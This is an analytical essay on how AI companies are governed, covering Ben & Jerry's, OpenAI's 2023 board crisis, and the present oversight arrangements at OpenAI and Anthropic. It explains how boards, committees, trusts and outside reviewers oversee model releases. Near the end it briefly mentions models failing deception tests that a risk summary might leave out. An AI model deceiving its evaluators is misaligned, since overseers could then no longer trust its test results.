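Unilever made the sales permanent, against the directors' wishes. If Unilever had been unable to sell the Israeli business, Zinger's licence would have expired at the end of 2022 and the directors might have got what they wanted. Their mission failed partly because they lacked real control. That explanation is closer to the usual criticism of independent controllers than Fried and Reiter acknowledge.

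*Social Mission Impossible* (2024) draws the opposite lesson from the same company. It argues that a subsidiary with a social purpose is exposed to an unchecked parent with different motives, and that the law should give the parent duties towards the subsidiary. Fried and Reiter would make controllers easier to remove. Both proposals fit the events, because the directors had enough power to start a damaging fight but not to win it.

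Magnum managed to replace the board, which also raises doubts about how secure these directors ever were. Fried and Reiter call them "fully insulated" from investors, yet a change to the bylaws was enough to force them out. Fried and Reiter respond that the change may prove illegal, and that for more than four years everyone behaved as if the owner could not remove the directors.

The directors turned Zinger's renewable licence into permanent ownership, which was a loss by their own standards. The loss was smaller than if they had started new sales, because Zinger had sold ice cream in these territories for decades and would probably have continued if the board had said nothing. Fried and Reiter suggest that the directors either misunderstood the limits of their power or cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

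### Would the same thing happen with a dangerous AI system?

An AI controller could misjudge their power in the same way. Suppose, using invented figures, that a controller expects a product to do 60 units of harm if the company releases it. If the controller objects, the owners may transfer the technology to a company with weaker safeguards, where it would do 90 units of harm. If the objection has a probability *p* of stopping the product permanently, expected harm after objecting is 90(1 − *p*). Objecting therefore reduces expected harm only if *p* is more than one-third.

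So a controller who is right about the danger can still make matters worse by objecting. Estimating *p* takes knowledge of contracts, the owners' alternatives and the staff's loyalties, rather than technical skill or policy skill in Weiss's sense. Fried and Reiter point out that an AI company's engineers could take an abandoned project to another firm or start one of their own, which no contract with the owners would prevent.

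In other respects, Ben & Jerry's is a poor guide to AI companies. Its directors and Unilever disagreed about values and about who had the right to decide. Neither side needed technical knowledge that the other lacked, so the case provides almost no evidence about whether outsiders would misjudge the risks of an AI model. It is also hard to say who was right, since people who agree on every fact about the West Bank still disagree about what a company should do there. By contrast, tests can at least partly show whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

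The case is more relevant to how interpretations of a broad mission can change over time. In 2000 nobody expected the board of an ice-cream company to end up in court over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Board members chose their successors for two decades, and the later directors interpreted the mission differently from the owner. A duty to benefit "all of humanity", as at OpenAI, leaves even more room for interpretation. A narrower duty, such as preventing large-scale accidents and misuse, would give controllers fewer subjects on which to act unexpectedly, but it would leave out harms that its drafters had not foreseen.

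Fried and Reiter write mainly about the risk to investors, who can lose money without the company becoming less safe. Investors' losses matter for safety when they make it harder for careful companies to raise money, or when they lead owners to dismantle the controls, as Magnum is accused of doing.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Some large companies have had a controlling trust or foundation without this kind of conflict. The Hershey Trust holds about 80% of the votes at The Hershey Company, the chocolate maker, and can choose all its directors. The trust exists to support a school and its pupils. The Novo Nordisk Foundation appoints a majority of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. The foundation's objectives are to give the company a stable basis and to fund medical research, diabetes research in hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes.

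Fried and Reiter argue that neither should reassure investors in OpenAI. The trust and the foundation need money for the school and the research, so, like other shareholders, they want their companies to stay profitable for a long time. Hershey's trustees would breach their duty if they chose directors who put other aims ahead of profit. Hershey is an "income-generating" company in the terms of Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, whom Fried and Reiter cite, whereas a nonprofit controls OpenAI to keep it pursuing a social goal.

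Even these arrangements have costs. Fried and Reiter cite a 2008 study by Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, which found that Hershey's other shareholders bear some losses because the trustees have their own preferences. The conflict remains, but it is milder because everyone involved needs the company to make money.

The evidence on performance is more favourable in Denmark, where foundations control many successful companies, including the brewer Carlsberg. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) examines how such companies are run. Eldar and Ørberg find that Novo Nordisk maximises the value of its cash flows much as its competitors do. This answers the common worry that a company will stagnate once no bidder can take it over and no activist investor can threaten its board. A foundation with a majority of the votes can also resist the amoral drift that Hart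 and Zingales describe, by refusing a bidder who plans to profit from pollution.

But a foundation that can refuse such a bidder may not want to. The Novo Nordisk Foundation depends on the company's profits, so it would lose income if the company withdrew a profitable drug over a doubtful risk. Neither it nor the Hershey Trust is strictly an independent controller, because each has a large financial stake even if the people who run it have none. Good financial results at these companies therefore provide little evidence of whether their controllers would give up profit for safety. The same question applies, less strongly, to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of the company it controls.

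Another group of companies avoids the conflict by having almost no outside investors. The family that owned the clothing company Patagonia gave its voting shares to a purpose trust in 2022 and the rest to a nonprofit. At the German engineering group Bosch, a charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares and a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. These controllers can sacrifice profit without harming investors who expected a return. An AI company could copy them only if its own income or donations could cover its computing costs. OpenAI tried donations first and found them too small.

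### How much can three companies prove?

Fried and Reiter's strongest claim is that both companies with fully insulated controllers suffered a public breakdown. Two cases are too few to show how often that happens. Even if only half of all such companies broke down, there would be a one-in-four chance that the first two both did. The count also leaves out how long each arrangement lasted. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's worked for 21 years before the board's public break with Unilever, longer than either OpenAI or Anthropic has existed.

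Breakdowns are also much easier to observe than successes. A lawsuit leaves hundreds of pages of filings, but a chief executive who drops a risky plan because the board would object may leave no record. The Waterbury factory is known only because the directors mentioned it in a later complaint. Any list of what controllers have done will therefore overrepresent their fights relative to their less visible effects, both good and bad.

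Fried and Reiter say that such controllers might work well elsewhere, even indefinitely, and that they do not know whether OpenAI's controllers are good for society. They advise investors to insist on an override like Anthropic's, but concede that an override also makes controllers less able to protect the public. If the owners of Ben & Jerry's could have dismissed its board at will, they would have avoided the 2021 fight, but they might also have closed the factory in 2008.

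## What did OpenAI's 2023 board crisis show?

OpenAI's directors had more power than those at Ben & Jerry's, because they did not share control with an owner. In November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later they agreed to take him back, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. Fried and Reiter count this as their second case of controllers who endangered investors and defeated their own purpose. Others blame the board's poor judgement or its lack of real power, and some think it was right about Altman.

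### A board with full legal control

The nonprofit's directors chose their own successors and ran the for-profit company beneath it. As far as Fried and Reiter can tell, the directors' only obligation was to pursue the nonprofit's mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most work at least as well as people) that benefits all of humanity.

Investors had accepted this in writing. Each received a statement warning that they could lose all their money and that it would be wise to view the investment "in the spirit of a donation". The statement put the duty to the mission above any obligation to make a profit. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but had no seat on the board.

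On the morning of 17 November, the board had six members:

| Director | Position | Role in the dismissal | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Dismissed | Returned as chief executive at once, and as a director in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | Chair of the board and co-founder | Resigned in protest | Left the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist and co-founder | Supported it, then regretted it | Left the board |
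| Helen Toner | AI researcher at Georgetown University | Supported it | Left the board |
| Tasha McCauley | Management scientist at the research organisation RAND | Supported it | Left the board |
| Adam D'Angelo | Former Facebook executive | Supported it | Stayed |

Three of the four directors who supported the dismissal were outsiders. The fourth, Sutskever, led the company's research, so the group did not lack technical skill. It also needed his vote, because the board would have split three to three if he had sided with Altman and Brockman.

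### Five days in November

At noon on Friday 17 November, the four directors told Altman on a video call that they were removing him as chief executive and director. Brockman was not on the call and resigned when he heard the news. By one account, the board had already demoted him and removed him from the board. The board appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. It said publicly that Altman's lack of candour had hindered its work, but gave no example.

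Microsoft learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. It said it remained committed to OpenAI, but privately pressed the board hard to reinstate Altman. Thrive Capital, a venture firm, led a similar campaign by other investors, and OpenAI's senior managers negotiated with the directors. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company die, one director answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

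On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. They told employees in a memo that they stood by Altman's dismissal as the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", to run a new AI research team.

By Monday about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned and the board resigned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. According to Weiss, some investors were considering writing their stakes down to zero.

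The board gave in on Wednesday 22 November. D'Angelo kept his seat and two new directors joined him: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer.

News reports and company statements agree on these events, but the participants dispute what happened in the negotiations. Much of the evidence comes from a 2026 trial in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owns a competing AI company, accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit mission. California Insider reports that Altman testified he returned at the board's invitation. According to the Daily Journal, he also said the directors "asked me to come back the next morning". But the directors' memo shows that, as a group, they were still refusing to reinstate him on the Sunday.

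Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had set the terms of his own return, including that the old board be removed and that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, approve the new one. *Elon Musk Had ‘Hair-Raising’ Idea of Passing OpenAI On to His Kids* reports that Molo presented texts between Altman, Nadella and Taylor from the weekend after Altman's dismissal. Musk had alleged in an earlier complaint that Altman "hand-picked" the new directors. The texts show that the three men were in contact, but not that Altman or Microsoft had the final say.

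### What the directors say they were not told

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Toner testified that she learned of the launch from screenshots on Twitter, according to Robertson and Lopatto's (2026) report on the trial. She said this had not surprised her, because she was used to the board knowing little about what was going on.

Toner had given two other examples in 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. Taylor replied in a statement to the podcast, and he and Summers also answered the former directors in *The Economist*.

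| What Toner says | Reply |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the board in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. | Taylor and Summers said OpenAI launched it as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. |
| Altman did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. | OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name was a temporary way to start it quickly, and that he had no financial interest in it. |
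| Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. | Taylor cited an outside review, which found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal. |

The reply about ChatGPT plays down the launch's importance but does not deny that the board was unaware of it. The reply about safety processes addresses why the board dismissed Altman, not whether the information he gave was accurate.

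Altman's general answer at the trial was that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that he denied misleading anyone at the company and said he was "not trying to deceive the board". Taylor and Summers wrote in 2024 that they had found him highly forthcoming during six months of almost daily contact with the company.

The ChatGPT launch is a clear example of the board's information disadvantage. Few people expected the product to become so popular, so managers may honestly have thought the launch too minor to mention. But the board could stop a release it thought dangerous only if it knew about that release. Letting managers decide which launches to report therefore lets them limit which ones the board can stop.

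Two of Altman's senior colleagues also testified about his honesty. When asked whether she had found him candid by the autumn of 2023, Murati paused for a long time and replied "not always", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. She agreed that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal.

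### How far was safety the reason?

Early press reports described a struggle between people who wanted to sell products quickly and people who feared that AI could threaten humanity. Altman had reportedly clashed with Toner over a research paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's. Fried and Reiter conclude from such reports that the directors acted at least partly because they thought Altman was releasing products too hastily and without enough openness, but they acknowledge that the directors may simply have disliked him.

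The people closest to the decision have mostly explained it differently. Toner testified that the directors acted on a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty, rather than on any single event. She said the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns. Shear wrote when he took over that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

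The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. It concluded that Altman's dismissal resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

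OpenAI published only this summary, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. The new directors who supervised the review also got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. But the review's main finding about motive is close to Toner's testimony, and she had no reason to help Altman.

The board therefore probably didn't dismiss Altman to stop a particular dangerous product, but safety could still have mattered indirectly. Part-time directors learn about most risks from the chief executive, so if they can't believe what he tells them, they can't judge whether the company is safe. A loss of trust would then be a safety problem even if no director could name an unsafe release.

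### What the court decided

The trial produced sworn testimony about the dismissal but no ruling on it. Musk's case concerned OpenAI's change from a nonprofit into a business with outside investors. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, reverse the restructuring and return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit.

On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, because he had known about the conduct in question as early as 2021 (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted the verdict. Because the jury found the suit late, it did not have to decide whether OpenAI had breached its charitable duties or whether Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

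Musk said he would appeal. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* reports that he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on these claims so that he could appeal immediately, but that by August 2026 she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. Competition claims against OpenAI and Microsoft remained open in the same case, and the judge had appointed a mediator. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI under competition law in Texas, and Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) reports that the trial is set for March 2027.

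The verdict therefore neither supports nor refutes the directors' account. The witnesses testified under oath, but many had something to gain or lose. Musk competes with OpenAI, Murati and Sutskever have founded competing companies, and Altman was defending his job.

### Why legal control was not enough

OpenAI's directors had much more formal control, the legal right to decide, than real control, the ability to make a decision last. Nobody outvoted the board or overturned its decision in court, and its legal power was the same on Wednesday as it had been on Friday. But by Wednesday, using that power might have left the directors in control of a company without employees.

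The informal levers that Weiss describes include money and computing power, and OpenAI got both largely from Microsoft. Because Microsoft was both investor and supplier, the board could not use one to limit the influence of the other.

Altman was hard to replace because other people's plans depended on him. Weiss notes that venture firms often choose a startup for its founders and may see little value in the company once those founders leave. The board found two interim chief executives within three days, but it could not find a replacement whom the staff and investors would accept.

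Employees had the most leverage, but only if they acted together. An engineer who resigned alone would have lost a well-paid job and perhaps valuable shares without changing the board's mind. Microsoft's offer removed most of that risk by promising employees work with the same colleagues under the same leader. It also meant they risked almost nothing by signing the letter, and nobody knows how many of the 700 who signed would have left.

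Microsoft had less to lose by carrying out its threat than an ordinary investor would. An investor who lets a startup fail usually loses the whole stake. Microsoft would have lost much of the value of its 49% stake, but could have hired the people who made it valuable. Investors had accepted in writing that the mission came first, which limited what they could legally demand but did not oblige anyone to keep working for OpenAI or supplying it with computers.

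Formal control still had some effect. Altman could not return as OpenAI's chief executive without the board's consent, and the directors obtained concessions in exchange: D'Angelo stayed on the board, Altman did not immediately regain his seat, and the new board commissioned the WilmerHale review. A purely advisory body could not have dismissed him or bargained over his return.

*Not for Private Gain*, a 2025 open letter criticizing OpenAI's restructuring, urged state officials to preserve the nonprofit's full control, including its power to dismiss executives. Weiss agrees that such rights are important, but argues that they don't settle who is in charge. He would also ask which of a startup's backers and staff it would be hurt most by losing.

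### How a threat moves a public-spirited controller

The directors' retreat does not prove they were weak or insincere. In Weiss's example, an investor's threat to end funding can make even a public-spirited controller leave out a safety feature. Suppose the product's net value to society is *V* without the feature and *V* + 10 with it, and closing the company has a value of 0.

A controller under no pressure can choose the better of *V* + 10 and 0. Under the threat, the choice is between *V* and 0. The threat therefore costs society

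*L* = max(*V* + 10, 0) − max(*V*, 0)

This gives Weiss's losses of 0, 5 and 10 when *V* is −15, −5 and 5. The loss stays at 10 for every higher value of *V*.

The controller might call the investor's bluff. Suppose the investor would carry out the threat with probability *q*. Refusing is then worth (1 − *q*)(*V* + 10) on average, and giving in is worth *V*. If *V* is positive, the controller should refuse when

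*q* < 10/(*V* + 10)

If the product is worth 5, the controller should give in only when the investor is more than two-thirds likely to carry out the threat, but if it is worth 90, a chance above 10% is enough. The more good a controller believes the company can do, the more they stand to lose by refusing and the easier they are to threaten, which is awkward for a company whose mission is to benefit all of humanity.

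OpenAI's directors were pressed to take back a chief executive rather than release a product, and their alternative was worse than closure. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, the work would have continued at a company without a board devoted to the public. Suppose the controller values this outcome at −20, an invented figure. The table compares the loss to society from the threat in each case.

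| Value without the feature | Loss if closing the company ends the work | Loss if the work moves elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| −15 | 0 | 15 |
| −5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, even a perfectly public-spirited controller releases the harmful products, because a harm of 5 or 15 is better than one of 20. The director who said that destroying the company could serve the mission was right only if destroying it would stop the work or make it safer, and that was hard to believe after Microsoft's offer.

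### Was the board right, clumsy or powerless?

Senior colleagues also distrusted Altman, which is the best evidence that the directors had good reason for their distrust. Murati and Sutskever knew the company from inside, and their complaints resemble Toner's. Yet both then asked for his return, and WilmerHale did not think his conduct required his removal.

It is less clear that the board had found a conflict of interest in Weiss's sense. Altman apparently held no shares in OpenAI at the time, although he had interests in companies that dealt with it. A chief executive without shares can still put growth or his own influence ahead of the public, but none of the testimony describes a release that Altman knew to be harmful. The directors may well have been right that they couldn't rely on him, but that would not show that he was endangering the public.

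The evidence of poor execution is stronger. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond. It also found that the board had not expected its decision to destabilise the company. Toner has said that the directors kept their plans secret because they thought Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out.

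That fear may have been reasonable, but secrecy left Microsoft no time to prepare and employees with an accusation but no evidence to weigh. The directors also chose an interim chief executive who was demanding their resignation three days later. These were mistakes about people and power, which neither technical nor policy skill would have prevented.

A better plan might not have saved the board. Microsoft would still have controlled the computers OpenAI relied on, and employees would still have had valuable shares to protect. The behaviour of Murati and Sutskever suggests that poor communication was not the only problem. They knew the complaints against Altman better than almost anyone and still preferred his return to the company's collapse, so an employee who had seen all the evidence could have made the same choice.

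In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote that they no longer believed an AI company's own governance could reliably withstand pressure from the profit motive, and called for government regulation. As directors on the losing side, they had an interest in blaming the structure rather than their own decisions. But the board never lost a vote or a lawsuit, which supports their argument.

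Fried and Reiter focus instead on the result. Altman stayed, most of the directors left, and the researchers whom the press described as most concerned about safety, including Murati and Sutskever, later quit to start competing companies. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI "may well have been rendered less safe". They doubt that directors chosen by people with money at stake would have caused such a crisis.

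The board clearly failed to achieve what it wanted, but it is harder to show that it made OpenAI less safe. Sutskever had been unhappy with Altman's leadership for a year and might have left anyway. Fried and Reiter themselves say only that the crisis may have caused or hastened the departures. Their account also depends on the board having dismissed Altman over safety, which the directors' testimony supports only indirectly. If the directors mainly wanted a chief executive whose word they could trust, they failed at that too, but succeeding would not necessarily have made OpenAI more cautious.

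The harm to investors is also less certain than the danger they faced. They came close to losing everything, yet by February 2024 an employee share sale valued OpenAI at $80 billion, almost three times its value a year earlier. Fried and Reiter can fairly say that the board took an enormous risk with other people's money, but the investors had agreed to that risk in writing, and they, Microsoft and the staff reversed the board's decision in less than a week.

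## How independent and how well informed are the controllers of OpenAI and Anthropic now?

The outside directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 held no shares in OpenAI, chose their own successors and could legally have let the company fail. The nonprofit's board still controls OpenAI, but almost all its members also joined the board of the business they supervise. Anthropic's trustees are more separate from their company and have less power over it. Since Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trustees have shared control of its board with the founders.

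### OpenAI's overlapping boards

The attorneys general of Delaware and California oversee charities in their states, so OpenAI could hardly restructure against their wishes. Both let the plan of October 2025 go ahead on conditions, of which five matter most for safety:

- Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission and not the stockholders' financial interests.
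- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, and can halt a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's.
- Within a year, at least one more Foundation director also had to be someone who does not sit on the company's board.

The second condition is stricter than Delaware's law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors weigh a danger to the public against profit. But someone must first decide that a question is about safety. One director might see launching a new feature early as an ordinary product decision, while another might think the feature needs more testing.

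When the restructuring took effect, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board, including Altman. This overlap keeps the Foundation better informed, because its directors hear about the business at first hand, but it also weakens their supervision. If the Foundation's directors voted to dismiss the company's board for approving an unsafe model, nearly all of them would be voting to remove themselves.

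Most of the Foundation's directors count as independent because they own no shares in OpenAI, but some have other business with the company. Bret Taylor, the chair, co-founded Sierra, which builds customer-service software partly on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe app offers those models. These interests are much smaller than a founder's stake, and there is no public evidence that they have affected a decision about safety.

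The Foundation itself received about 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth some $130 billion at the time, and plans to spend the money on charitable work. A decision that lowered OpenAI's value by 1% would have cost the Foundation about $1.3 billion.

This stake could mislead even a director who cares only about the public. In the earlier example, a release is worth $80 million to the owners but costs society $60 million overall. The Foundation would receive about $21 million of the owners' gain. A director who believed that a dollar of the Foundation's grants does four times as much good as a dollar held by anyone else would conclude that the release benefits society. The director might be right about the grants, but has a reason to overestimate their value.

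### Anthropic's trustees

Anthropic's trustees own no stock in the company. Their trust holds a single Class T share, which it cannot sell and which pays nothing. Four trustees were serving in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relays a report by Fortune.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | 2023 |
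| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Astrophysicist at Harvard | October 2026 |

The fifth seat was still vacant then. Only Shah remains from the group the company chose in 2023. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* listed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a legal scholar, as a trustee in July, but he had left by October.

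The trustees choose their own successors "in consultation with Anthropic", as Anthropic put it when Cuéllar joined. Consultation doesn't give the company a veto, and the company may know of good candidates whom the trustees have never met. But trustees who serve one-year terms and discuss each appointment with the executives might avoid candidates the executives dislike. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened, because neither side publishes the names of candidates it rejected.

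### Four seats out of seven

News reports usually say that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is more cautious. It says that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove a majority of the directors.

The exception is the fourth seat, which the trust can't fill on its own. According to the Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors directly, and stockholders elect another three in a vote that the founders control. The trust nominates the seventh director, who holds the fourth seat, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

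The seventh director's vote matters only when the other six are evenly split, for example if the trust's three directors want to delay a model and the three the founders elected do not.

| Seventh director | Votes for delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the delay | 4 of 7 | The board delays the model |
| Opposes the delay | 3 of 7 | The release goes ahead, and the trust cannot replace the seventh director alone |
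| Seat empty because the committee refused the trust's nominee | 3 of 6 | A tie, so the proposal fails |

In the last two cases, the executives can carry on with their plan. The trust therefore needs the founders' cooperation to appoint a majority of the board. The founders cannot choose the seventh director either, but a deadlock harms them less because they already run the company.

Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but exempts any company in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because its trust can do so. The Standard reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. The exemption therefore gave a founder a say over one of the trust's own seats.

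Jesse Fried, who warned investors about Ben & Jerry's, thinks these changes "watered down" the trust's authority but did not "fundamentally change the governance of the company" (*After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, The Irish Times, 2026, first published in The New York Times). His second remark is fair for ordinary business, where directors rarely divide by who elected them. It is less convincing for a serious dispute over safety, because under the 2023 design the trust was eventually to elect three of five directors without anyone's consent.

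### The founders' half of the vote

The founders control the other three seats through Founder LLC, a company that holds a single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including elections for the three directors the trust does not choose. All the ordinary shares together carry the rest. The founders' percentage stays the same however many new shares the company issues.

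Each founder who remains with the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Four of the seven can therefore decide. Each founder held between 241 million and 245 million shares in September 2026, counting some stock options, so any four owned only about 7% of the company. As founders leave, fewer people control the whole 50.1%.

Anthropic argues that the founders will protect its mission from market pressure. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, one of the smallest stakes of any founder in his position in recent decades. The founders needed special votes because, with ordinary shares, they could soon have lost control to investors who had no commitment to safety.

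The founders still have a great deal of money at stake. At the offer price of $83, each founder's holding was worth about $20 billion. If delaying a model lowered the share price by 1%, each would lose about $200 million on paper. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which would cut each founder's personal loss to about $40 million, but they might also care how much the charities receive.

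Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds, objects that "ultimately the founders are accountable to themselves". His group speaks for shareholders, who might as easily want the founders to be less cautious as more cautious. But his objection also applies to the public, which cannot vote the founders out either. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders may differ from those of other shareholders, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

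### What the controllers know

Under the conditions of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees. He also receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus additional information about safety and security. Few outside supervisors have this access, which lets him compare what executives tell his committee with what they tell the board. But the comparison won't help him if executives leave the same information out of both accounts.

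Kolter heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and has studied how to make AI systems resist attacks. In late 2025 the committee's other members were D'Angelo; Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer and former senior Sony executive. The group had technical and policy skills, but it relied heavily on Kolter, who had a full-time job elsewhere, for its knowledge of how large models fail.

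Anthropic's trustees do not sit on its board, but they advise the directors and executives and are entitled to advance notice of certain major actions. They also reportedly receive regular safety briefings, can ask for an outside review of the company's risk reports, and approve the reviewer. The right to an outside review could be the most valuable of these, because the reviewer can look for failures that a summary leaves out, such as those in the three deception tests in the earlier example. But the trustees must first suspect that a report needs checking, and the reviewer can examine only what the company provides.

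The trustees' experience is mainly in health, security policy, economics and physics. Anthropic describes the trust as having expertise in AI safety, but none of the four trustees serving in October had made a career of AI safety research. Stubbs comes closest to the technical work. He has written about research that other scientists cannot reproduce because AI models give different answers to the same question, and he belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology.

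This is why thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". He believes that advanced AI could kill everyone, so he judges the trustees by whether they could recognise and prevent that. Someone more worried about unemployment might prefer Bernanke to another computer scientist. Trustees whose main power is to choose directors also need to be able to judge people at least as much as they need to be able to judge AI models.

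Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that people immersed in Silicon Valley may sincerely believe their work is good for humanity without ever asking how to measure whether it is. This is a reason to want trustees from outside the industry, such as health administrators or economists, who are more likely to ask. But they may be unable to judge the answer when it depends on how a model behaves.

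Their short service is a more immediate problem. Bernanke had been a trustee for less than five months when Anthropic listed its shares, and Stubbs for only weeks. Even able people need longer than that to learn which managers are frank and which questions get useful answers.

Anthropic's board also has its own safety and risk committee. The Standard reported in October that its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official and former Microsoft finance chief. Narasimhan knows an industry where companies must test a product for years before selling it, and where insiders have strong reasons to hope for good results. Neither man has worked as an AI researcher. If the studies of banks are a guide, experience in a related business helps but doesn't replace experience in AI.

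The listing will lead to more disclosure. Stavros Gadinis, the law professor who discussed the Twitter takeover, expects investors to ask many more questions now that Anthropic is public, and he expects the company to answer them to win their trust. Its answers will be most detailed on subjects that affect the share price. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told The New York Times that many investment managers called him before the listing to learn about the business, but few asked about its governance.

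### Who can stop a model

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power over model releases. It can require more safeguards or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Executives normally decide whether to release a model, with advice from an internal safety group, and the committee can review their decision.

This gives a veto to people with some expertise and good access to information, the arrangement that did best in most of the earlier examples. Its weakness is that the Foundation's board fills the committee, and most of that board also runs the company. Directors who had approved a launch in one role would have to accept the committee's objection to it in the other.

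The trust has no comparable veto. Its power, as NDTV Profit explains, comes from choosing directors, so the trustees cannot block a release or dismiss the chief executive. They can warn the board and, if the directors ignore them, replace the ones they elect. Gadinis adds that the trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions of these directors".

If Anthropic's trustees learned on a Monday that the company would release a model they considered dangerous that Friday, they would be unlikely to stop it in time. They would have to agree among themselves, find replacements for up to three directors, and hope that the new directors shared their view and could win a fourth vote. OpenAI's committee would only need to meet and decide. The trust is better suited to problems that develop slowly, such as a board that repeatedly approves doubtful releases.

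Anthropic also has no publicly known rule like OpenAI's, which requires directors to ignore profit when they decide about safety. Anthropic's directors have only the balancing duty that applies at any public benefit corporation. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its mission, but this does not oblige the directors to do so.

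Underwood said in an article carried by The Irish Times that he is confident Anthropic would put safety ahead of profit. Unlike most critics, he has seen its managers at work. But he is predicting how they would behave, and the reason for having a trust is that such predictions can be wrong.

### Who can overrule the controllers

Investors in OpenAI cannot vote out the Foundation's directors, as Fried and Reiter complain. An attorney general can take the directors to court if they breach their duties, and must receive notice of important changes to the company's governance. These rules do not protect the directors from the pressures that defeated the board in 2023. Microsoft held about 27% of the company after the restructuring and continued to supply much of its computing power.

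Investors have always had the power to override Anthropic's trust. For years outsiders could not tell how strong this power was, because the company had said only that using it would take a large supermajority of stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Anthropic had almost nothing to lose by publishing the percentages and probably kept them secret because they would look bad.

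The complaint about secrecy was reasonable, since secrecy gave outsiders a reason to doubt the strength of Anthropic's trust, but they could not infer from it how weak the trust was. A 60% voting threshold would make the trust easy to overrule, whereas at 90% Amazon or Google could protect it just by abstaining, if they held enough votes. Companies also keep contracts private out of habit or on legal advice.

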